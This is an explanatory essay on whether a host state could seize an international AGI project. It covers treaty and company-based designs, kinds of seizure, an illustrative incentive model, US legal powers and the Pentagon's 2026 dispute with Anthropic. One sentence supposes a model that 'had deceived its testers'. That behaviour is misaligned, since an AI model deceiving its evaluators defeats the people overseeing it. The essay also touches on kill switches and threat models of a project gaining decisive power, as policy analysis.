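# Could the host country seize an international AI project?

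## What is an international AI project, and what could its host country do to it?

An international AI project is an organisation or company that develops advanced artificial intelligence under the shared control of several countries. Its advocates mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. They want to build it jointly partly because the computers for the largest models may come to cost more than most states or companies could pay, but mainly because a country that built AGI alone might end up dominating all the others.

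The host of an international AI project is the state where its laboratory or computers are located, and the other member states are its partners. A project with computers in several countries has several hosts, though one of them will usually matter most. Because the host has the police, the courts and the electricity grid, while the partners have only a treaty or perhaps shares, there is a worry that the host might one day seize the project. Seizure here means any act by which a host takes control of the project's assets, whether or not it takes ownership or pays compensation.

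### Two designs, and what the host could do lawfully under each

In the Forethought research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill described one of the more concrete designs, "Intelsat for AGI". He modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Companies and other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would agree not to train AI models above a set size without the project's approval, so a partner that lost access to the project would have no large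 national programme to fall back on.

Votes would follow equity, which the plan divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which keep to the limits on training | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders (six). These decisions include what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release one for others to run. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the reason for this split is that the other countries need influence over only a few decisions, while the United States can "call the shots day to day".

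The United States could also veto major decisions, because everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note counts enforcing the project's own agreements as a major decision. So if the United States broke the treaty, it could use its votes to stop the project from responding.

Major decisions are harder to pass because they need two-thirds of the vote. The United States and all eight other founders together hold 67%, just enough, and a separate rule lets any four of the eight block a proposal by refusing consent. The draft treaty leaves that rule out and keeps only the two-thirds vote. Without the rule, the other eight could not block anything by themselves with their 15%, since the United States could seek its missing votes among the later buyers. Companies would receive profits but no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project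 counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. This is probably an oversight in a draft whose author calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

Under the founders' rule, the main host could run the project from day to day and veto any large change without sending in officials. It could not use its votes to deploy a model, release one or change a model's values against the wishes of four other founders, so it might resort to force or law to do those things. Forethought proposes kill switches and split-up copies of the models in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

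*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a project built around a company instead of a treaty. In its main example, an "AGI Corp" has its legal home in the United States and sells shares worldwide to private investors, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including rivals, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. Different classes of share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes, so that profits could spread more widely than control. Bostrom thinks the present industry already roughly resembles this arrangement. It stretches the idea of a joint project somewhat, because governments would share control with other shareholders. But foreign owners would face much the same problem as foreign partners in a treaty-based project, because what they own would be under another state's law.

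Under Bostrom's proposal, the host could decide many questions without owning any shares. Like any government, it could forbid the sale of a product it thought unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards, or insist on vetting the technical staff. Bostrom would let the host keep these powers but have it promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. He hopes that wide shareholding, including among the host's own elites, would help hold the host to that promise.

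Other designs differ in location and degree of control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore, with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and the leading companies pool their resources in a partnership where the US government would probably make the final decisions.

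### What there is to take

The bulkiest asset is compute, the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses. The investment would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The partners could not move all this across a border at short notice. Lorries could in principle carry the chips away, but the chips would be of little use without another building that had a comparable power supply. Nor could the partners quickly buy replacements, because many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies in the world. If those suppliers were in partner countries, the host would also find it hard to expand what it had seized.

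Model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model and are learned in training, are a very different sort of property because they can be copied without removing the original. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the partners keep a backup abroad, they need not lose the model in a seizure. But they cannot undo the loss of exclusive control, because even a host that returned the weights could not prove that it had kept no copy.

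The project also has research methods: its code, its training recipes, and its records of what it tried and what failed. These files are as easy to copy as the weights but probably harder to use, since much of what a laboratory knows is never written down. They matter more for building the next model than for using the present one, so a host that took only the weights would have a model that became outdated as others improved on it.

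That makes the staff important, and they are the asset a host can least easily take. It can offer them jobs, stop them from leaving or threaten them with prosecution, but it can hardly make unwilling people do good research. Foreign staff might go home and take their know-how with them, and the host might need years to replace them. Belfield lists talent, chips, data and energy as the four things that large training runs need, and sees talent as a main contribution that Britain and Canada could make to an allied project.

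If the project built AGI as Forethought defines it, the system could do everyone's work, including the researchers'. A host that held the system's weights, and the compute to run many copies of it, would depend much less on persuading the staff to stay. So the partners could not count on their own scientists leaving as a safeguard late in the project, however well that might work early on.

### Takeover, raid and coercion

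In a takeover, the host gains control of the project. It may expropriate the project, using state power to take ownership of its property. This is called nationalisation if the state then keeps and runs the enterprise. It may requisition the project's property, forcing the project to sell or lend it in an emergency. Or it may appoint new managers without changing who owns the project. For example, a host's parliament could pass an emergency law on a Friday that places the project's data centres under the defence ministry. On Monday the engineers would return to work under a new director, and the partners would receive a letter saying that a court will set their compensation later. The host would then have the compute and the weights, and might have most of the staff.

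In a raid, the host comes in, takes what it wants and leaves. For example, police with a warrant to investigate espionage might search the laboratory, copy its servers as evidence, arrest two foreign researchers and leave the same day. The project would still own all its property and its managers would keep their posts, but the state would have a copy of the weights. A raid is easier than a takeover to carry out and to deny or explain away. Because the weights fit on a hard drive, a raid may also achieve nearly as much, provided the host has its own compute.

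In coercion, the host pressures the people who control the project's property, without taking the property itself, by giving orders, making threats, or withholding something the project needs. For example, an energy regulator might tell the project that its new data centre cannot have a grid connection this year, while a minister lets the director know that the connection would be approved if a certain partner lost access to the newest model. No official has entered the building, and there may be no document to show a court. Coercion can also be the hardest of these acts for partners to detect, because a director who gives in has good reason to present the decision as his own.

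Theft by outsiders is a separate problem. Spies or hackers from a non-member state have to get in unseen and usually lose their access once someone notices them, whereas a host can arrive openly with a warrant and stay. Defences against outsiders may also make the host more dangerous. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, and expects that companies aiming for the upper levels, which would protect them against foreign states, may need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies. In a joint project those agencies would normally be the host's, so the people protecting the weights from foreign spies would answer to the government that the partners most need to guard against.

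Ordinary regulation is harder to separate from coercion. In the same paper, Belfield suggests that governments could require risk assessments before large training runs, audits of data centres and official approval before a model's release. A host that applied such rules to every AI developer on its soil would be regulating in the ordinary way. It would be closer to coercion if the host applied them only to the joint project, or granted a permit only in exchange for something the partners had refused it. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and a host will nearly always be able to cite a safety or security reason, sometimes a good one. Bostrom calls the extreme form of such control "de facto expropriation". The American government already has great influence over its privately owned defence contractors through its purchases, security clearances and export rules, and investors in an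 AGI company might fear that similar controls would leave them with little more than their shares.

### What evidence there is

No joint project of this kind is in operation as of December 2026, so no host has had the chance to seize one. The nearest is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory that the European Commission and seven EU countries (Germany, France, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg) launched on 2 December. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), reports starting funds of more than €1 billion and plans for 100 million hours of chip time a year from public computers. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, a tiny fraction of what Belfield foresees for the largest training run of 2030. The laboratory's legal body still awaits approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team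 up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The founders intend the laboratory to practise open science, and a host gains little by seizing a laboratory to get results that it publishes.

Shared compute hosted in one country is further along. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, a machine for Finland that six countries and EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, are jointly funding. But LUMI-AI is for other people's research, and its owners aren't trying to build AGI with it.

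The evidence about seizure therefore has to come from elsewhere. One source is the record of how states have behaved as hosts of shared laboratories, satellites and weapons programmes. Belfield warns against relying too heavily on the best-known cases (the particle physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER) because they have no significant military uses and frontier AI does. A host that left a particle accelerator alone may never have had a reason to seize it. He finds a closer match in the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with paying allies who received different degrees of access. Governments' dealings with technology companies show which legal powers a state will actually use against a firm it considers vital, although no treaty protected those firms. There is no precedent for the situation that worries the planners most, in which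 the host believes AGI is months away, so one can only reason about what its government would stand to gain or lose.

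## Why would a host turn against a project it agreed to?

A government that agrees to host a joint project may fully intend to keep its promises. At first it needs the partners' money, chips and scientists, so it has to offer good terms. Later the partners have paid, most of what they paid for is within the host's reach, and the host needs them less. Economists have studied this change mainly in dealings between governments and foreign companies, and political scientists have studied something similar between rival states. Applying their theories to a joint AI project means reasoning about incentives.

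### How the bargain changes once the partners have paid

The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), thinking mainly of natural resources. A company that wants to mine copper can at first choose between countries, so governments compete for it with low taxes and few conditions. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the company's assets then become hostages and bargaining power passes to the host. Host governments now ask the company "What have you done for me lately?", as Eden (2000) puts it in *The realist adjusts the sails*.

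Rich democracies also change the terms of projects they agreed to. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil in several steps, from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*). The oil companies couldn't move their fields to escape the tax. The price of oil had also more than doubled over the same period, so there was more to tax.

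The same thing can happen between any two parties when one of them builds something that is useful only to the other. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) calls this the "fundamental transformation". Many suppliers may bid for a contract, but the winner then buys machines and trains workers to suit one customer, and these would be worth much less to anybody else. The customer would often struggle to find another supplier too, so either side can demand better terms by threatening to walk away, which economists call hold-up. In a joint AI project, the partners could not move their data centres out of the host country, and the host would depend on foreign engineers and chipmakers that it could not easily replace.

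A detailed contract can only help so much, because nobody can list every future event. Williamson quotes a 32-year contract for supplying coal to a Nevada power company in which both sides admit that there will be omissions. They promise to correct any unfair result together, and to go to arbitration if they cannot agree within sixty days. But *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), argued that parties tend to abandon the spirit of cooperation when something disrupts the contract and the stakes are high. A treaty on AGI would probably meet both conditions, because it would set rules for a technology that did not yet exist, and the gaps in those rules would matter most when the technology arrived.

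Two firms in this position can merge, which is often the best remedy in Williamson's theory, but states cannot. He also discussed a remedy that leaves the parties separate, in which one side gives the other a hostage, meaning something it will lose if it cheats. For example, a restaurant chain might require each branch owner to rent the site from the chain on a short lease. If the owner lets quality slip, the chain can end the lease, and he loses whatever he spent on the building. A host could similarly leave money or part of its own computing capacity in the partners' hands. But whoever holds a hostage may find an excuse to keep it, so a host will be reluctant to hand over anything large enough to restrain it. Without some such arrangement, the host holds the partners' investment in the project as a hostage, while they hold nothing of the host's.

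States also lack a court that can force them to pay. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer was that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself for the future. It may sincerely offer its neighbour generous terms, but in ten years it will be strong enough to break them, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the state making it will later gain by breaking it. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006 and stressed that agreements are in most danger when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

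AGI might cause the largest such shift there has been. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) worry that the first project to build it could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country. They imagine the project automating nearly the whole economy, raising an army very quickly and disarming the other powers without bloodshed. They call this speculative, but if the host thought it even fairly likely, its partners could put little trust in its promise to respect the treaty afterwards, because it would expect them to have no means left of punishing it.

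The partners can foresee that the host might seize the project, so they might hold back their best technology or insist on safeguards, such as a way to disable the computers from abroad. But a host that expected these safeguards to end its chance of a seizure might act sooner, before they were installed and perhaps years before AGI.

### A simple model of the temptation

A small formula makes it easier to see what drives the decision. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let W be the total value of the project, s the share of that value the host gets by staying in, q the share it could obtain by seizing the project, and C the cost of the penalties it would suffer. The host gains by seizing if

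(q − s)W > C.

The share q will normally be less than 1, because some staff would leave and some equipment would stop working without the partners' help. Suppose s is 0.52, the share the United States would get under MacAskill's plan if benefits followed equity, and C is 30, in the same units as W. If the host could obtain 90% of the value by force, it would gain an extra 38% of W, so seizure would leave it better off once W passed about 79. If it could obtain only 60%, it would gain an extra 8%, and W would have to pass 375. If it could obtain no more than 52%, seizure would never leave it better off.

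The penalty in this example is fixed while the gain from seizure grows with the project, so a penalty that looks frightening when the treaty is signed may be trivial by the time it matters. Doubling the penalty, C, doubles the project value at which seizure becomes worthwhile for the host. If the project's value doubled every year, that would protect the partners for only one more year. Reducing q from 0.9 to 0.6 would protect them better than quadrupling C. A penalty that grew in proportion to the project's value, W, would keep up with the gain from seizure.

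The host might be able to gain a larger share by threatening to seize the project, without actually doing so. If q is 0.9 and W is 100, the host would do equally well by seizing the project or by staying in with a 60% share. The partners should then offer slightly more than 60%, because a seizure would leave them with 10% at most. Once W reached 300, the host could hold out for 80%. This is a numerical version of Vernon's bargain, and it suggests that partners should expect coercion more often than takeover. But control of a powerful AI system, unlike profits, is hard to divide. Fearon's argument also implies that the host could make a new demand the following year, so the partners might see little point in giving way.

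The formula leaves out the value of denying the technology to others. A government that cares about its military position may want a lead over other countries more than the technology itself. Bostrom thinks a host might restrict the sale of advanced AI abroad for this reason, and that very fast economic growth in one country could unsettle the military balance even if nobody had designed the AI for war. If denial is worth a share d of W, the host seizes when (q − s + d)W > C. A host might then seize a project even though doing so would destroy much of the value.

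Repeated dealings discourage a host from breaking its agreement. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company and a host deal with each other every year with no fixed end, and no court can enforce their contract. If the host confiscates one year's output, the company stops investing, so the host keeps its word as long as the future income is worth more to it than that year's output. The best contract in the model starts with a small investment and delays payments to the host. As those payments get closer, the host has more to lose by cheating, so the company can safely invest more.

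The table shows the value of W above which the host gains by seizing the project, with C at 30 and s at 0.52 throughout. In the third column, denying the technology to others is worth 10% of W to the host. In the last column, the host would lose future dealings worth 60 on top of the penalties.

| Share the host could obtain by seizing | Basic case | With the value of denial | With future dealings at stake |
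|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79 | 63 | 237 |
| 60% | 375 | 167 | 1,125 |
| 50% | never | 375 | never |

The last column is reassuring only if there will be future dealings. Thomas and Worrall note that in a final period the host "would certainly expropriate", and that a company which knew this would not invest. In most industries this hardly matters, because governments always want more factories. For AGI it may be the main difficulty, because a host with a system that could do the work of the partners' scientists might not expect to need the partners again. If a project were worth 150 and the host could obtain 90% of that, the host would gain 57 by seizing it but lose 30 in penalties and 60 in future dealings, so it would stay in. If it came to value those dealings at less than 27, it would seize the project, even with nothing else changed. In practice W would probably be rising at the same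 time.

Penalties also stop deterring the host once the partners have used them. In 1962 the United States Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to any country that took American property and failed to meet its obligations within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall, the government invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several American companies. Sri Lanka had then already lost the aid, so it nationalised almost all the rest of the business. If the partners in an AI project answered a police raid with every sanction they had, the host would have little reason not to go further.

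### Would the host see the decisive moment coming?

These calculations depend on the value the host believes the project has, which may be far from its actual value. MacAskill and Hadshar say that the power of the first AGI project would depend on how fast AI capabilities rise, how long the rise lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. They think no one yet knows the answers, and they allow that at one extreme competitors might soon catch up and little might happen. In that case W would grow gradually, giving the host time to test its partners with small demands and the partners time to respond.

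A sudden jump would be harder for everyone to handle. Bostrom warns that ordinary regulation could not keep up with very rapid progress, so much would depend on the judgement of the people in charge. They would probably include the project's managers and a few of the host's officials. If the host's security agencies guarded the laboratory, its government might hear of a breakthrough before the partners' governments did, though it might not understand it.

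A host might seize the project for a small chance at a very valuable model. Suppose it thinks the next model will probably be worth 50, too little to justify a seizure, but might be worth 1,000. With q at 0.9 and the penalty at 30, and ignoring future dealings, the host would gain on average by seizing if it put the chance of the higher value above about 3%. A host that could wait for the results would usually do so, because seizing early gives up everything the partners would have contributed later. The small chance of a high value therefore matters mainly to a host that believes it won't get another opportunity to seize, perhaps because the partners are about to move the weights abroad or because a war seems near.

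### Reasons other than gain

A host may also turn against the project out of fear, for example of leaks. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could keep its models and research secret. If the host's security service believed that a foreign researcher was copying the weights for a hostile state, the government might remove all the foreign staff at once. In the formula, it would have decided that s was much smaller than the treaty promised, because a share in something is worth less when a rival has it too.

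A rival's progress could have a similar effect. If another country seemed to be ahead, the host might blame slow joint decisions and take the project over to speed it up. The host also faces a danger that its partners largely escape. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that countries left outside the project might steal the weights or even attack it physically if they feared it would come to rule the world. Because a physical attack would hit the host's territory, its government would have some reason to feel that it should not have to wait for a vote before responding.

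The host might instead think, perhaps rightly, that the project itself was dangerous, for example because a model had deceived its testers and the other members wanted to release it anyway. A government with this motive would want to stop the project rather than use it, so it would care little about q. Making the project useless to whoever seized it would not deter such a government.

Public anger is a more familiar motive. Bostrom thinks American defence companies have protected themselves fairly well against their government by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. An AI company could also lobby and hire former officials, but it would employ few people for its size, so politicians would have fewer workers' votes to fear losing. It might also earn enormous profits while the public blamed it for destroying jobs. A joint project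 would probably be an even easier target if some of those profits went to foreigners. Seizing it would then win votes at home, which would offset some of the penalty C in the formula.

Finally, a later government may not honor a treaty that an earlier one signed. Thomas and Worrall mention Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72 among the places where large expropriations followed a change of regime. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, purely as an illustration, that at any time there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of four democracies had to conspire before the project could serve an autocrat, the chance would fall well below 1%, which they offer as an argument for building AGI jointly. But if the host can seize the project alone, the chance is 20% again, and the chance that such a leader holds office at some point during the treaty is higher,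 because the treaty has to survive several elections.

### What might hold the host back

Hosts have kept their agreements more often than the theory might suggest. Thomas and Worrall, writing in 1990, cite a count in which 76 developing countries forced the owners of at least 1,535 foreign firms to give them up between 1960 and 1976. Those firms made up only about 4% of the foreign-owned business in those countries by book value, and there were no major expropriations from 1978 to 1990. Thomas and Worrall suggest several explanations, including weaker prices for raw materials, which made seizure less attractive.

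Many economists would add that governments honor contracts with foreign firms because they fear losing foreign capital. Wellhausen (2012), in a doctoral thesis on emerging economies, found that this fear could not fully explain their behavior, because countries differ enormously in how well they respect those contracts. The record is also weak evidence about a host that thinks it is about to obtain AGI, because it concerns firms whose value varied within ordinary limits.

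Some economists doubt that the obsolescing bargain applies to manufacturing, where a foreign company can keep offering the host something new. In the Mexican car industry, according to research that Thomas and Worrall cite, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, so bargaining power may have moved away from the host. Chemical companies divided their investments into stages, even though this was somewhat less efficient, so that they would have something left to offer whenever the host pressed them. An AI project is more like these industries than like a copper mine, because its models go out of date quickly and it needs a steady supply of new chips and ideas.

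If the partners controlled part of the chip supply chain, they could stop supplying a host that seized the project. MacAskill and Hadshar think that if one country were building AGI alone, others could obtain the weights by threatening war or threatening to withhold essential components. A host that seized a joint project would be in the same position. It would lose foreign customers as well as suppliers. But an embargo would also hurt the partners' own chipmakers, which might make the threat less believable. An embargo would also work slowly, because it would stop the host from expanding its data centres but not from running the chips it already had. It should therefore deter a host that expects to need several more generations of hardware, but might not deter one that believes it already has enough.

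A host that seized the project would also lose whatever the partners had promised in return for joining. Under MacAskill's plan, they would have agreed not to train their own large models. That promise could be worth more to the United States than the extra share it would gain by force, because it would leave the country with fewer competitors. A seizure would release the partners from the promise and give them a strong reason to start a rival project with whatever staff and copies they had kept. But they might need years to catch up, and a host that thought AGI was months away might not worry about a rival.

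## What powers do likely hosts have over an AI lab, and how have they used them?

The United States would be the main host under MacAskill's plan and in Bostrom's main example, and many of the leading AI companies are already there. The US government has never taken over one of these companies, but it has laws it could use to force a company to serve the military, keep foreign staff away from its research, or freeze its foreign owners' shares. In 2026 it used some of its powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A treaty might exempt a joint project from some of these laws, but without one they would all apply, as they do to ordinary companies.

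### Orders to supply the military

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), explains how the act could apply to an AI company. The best-established power under the act lets the government put its orders ahead of every other customer's, so a company that sold access to a model would have to serve the military first. The government uses this power regularly, including for software.

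The act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s, so its limits are largely untested. An order giving the military most of a joint project's chips for six months would be a new use of the power, but it would fit the act's wording fairly well, because a data centre is a facility and computing time is a service that data centres already sell.

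The act's reach over the model itself is much less certain, and depends a lot on whether the government wants something the company already makes. Suppose a company sells a model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the government wants it without the condition. The government can argue that the product is the same because the weights are. The company can reply that the condition is part of the service and that it has never sold the model without it. The regulations help the company a little, since they normally let it refuse a buyer who will not meet its usual terms. But the Commerce Department can override that, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

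Forcing a company to retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act covers products a company does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The company could argue that training a model is speech, which the government may not dictate, but the courts have not settled this.

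When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. This is only a partial precedent, because the FBI was relying on a general procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly gives the government power to compel companies.

A demand for a copy of the weights would probably fall in between. The weights already exist, but a company that sells only access to its model has never offered them to anyone. Disobeying an order under the act can be a crime, so the company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do this within days.

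The act does not let the president take ownership of a company. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A separate law on military conscription still lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses certain military orders. That law covers "articles or materials", which may not include an AI model.

Presidents have found many new uses for the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 the administration planned to use it to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A definition broad enough to include fuel production would also include advanced AI.

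### Laws that treat foreigners differently

Some American laws would matter more to a joint project than to a purely American company. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, which would include the foreign partners' shares in a project. The partners would still own their shares, but they could not sell or vote them without a licence. The president can confiscate foreign property under this act only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from those who took part.

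A host could use export rules to cut off partner countries' scientists from the project without seizing any property. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in California. If the US government put the project's training methods on its control list, a Dutch or Korean engineer might need a licence to attend a meeting about them.

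Secrecy rules could have the same effect. The US government can classify work done for the military, though generally not research that a private company does for itself, and security clearances normally go only to American citizens. So the more the project worked with the host's security agencies, the less of it the partners' staff might be allowed to see.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution gives owners some protection by requiring the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In 1931 the Supreme Court applied this to a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned during the First World War. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can count as property. Foreign investors in an AI project would therefore have a claim, perhaps even if the government only copied the model.

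A compensation requirement makes a taking more expensive but does not prohibit it. Because compensation grows with the project's value, it is the kind of penalty that deters best under the formula in the previous section. But courts usually award market value, so a host that knew of a breakthrough before investors did could buy the project cheaply. The partners would also get money instead of the say they wanted in how the AI is used. A government that only restricts what a company may do with its property usually owes nothing.

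A president who wants to take over a company also needs authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later, and he returned the mills. If a government held an AI lab for that long, it might keep a copy of the model even after returning the lab.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

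The American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

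On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein noted that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

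Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month handover. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

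Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She pointed out that the Pentagon's only explanation was a four-page memo dated after Hegseth had announced his decision. The Pentagon's lawyers had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but they dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military had installed them.

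The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law even if its motives are good. It reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to switch off a model already in use, but trains each new version and could build new restrictions into it. The majority also wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning ones that are never updated.

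| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in dispute | Designation under an older procurement law; the order to all agencies; the ban on dealings with military contractors | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who is a risk under that law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
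| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, and the government had told that court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider boycott is blocked.

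This may change, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

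### How far the courts protected Anthropic

The courts helped Anthropic considerably. The March injunction came within a month of the announcement. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it would otherwise lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The lawsuit also made the under secretary's memo and emails public. Such disclosure would help partners in a joint project, because coercion is often hard to prove.

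The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene early. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, weighing the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. A host would probably seize a joint project at a similar or tenser moment, and its judges might be just as reluctant to interfere.

Foreign partners might also have weaker rights than Anthropic. Lin suggested that the older law omits the usual hearings because adversaries are mostly foreigners with no constitutional right to them. A project incorporated in the United States could sue as Anthropic did, but a partner government might find it harder to sue in its own name.

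The D.C. Circuit's reading could hurt foreign partners who want a kill switch that would let them disable the project's computers. Michael had worried that Anthropic might make its software stop working, and the company answered that it had no way to do so. If those partners could disable the computers, the Pentagon would have a much stronger case for calling the project a risk.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the case did not test a takeover. Such threats can work even if the government never issues an order. Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and quotes Baker as saying that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic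 would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The government's side has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In MacAskill's plan, four of the other eight founders could stop the project from deploying a model. The host's military would presumably object to this foreign veto even more than to a private one.

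### Shares, nationalisation and new laws

A government can also gain influence over a company by buying part of it. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that the United States acquired stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, in industries such as chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The first was the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of it for $8.9 billion, becoming its largest shareholder. The government had already promised Intel much of that money as grants but had not yet paid it.

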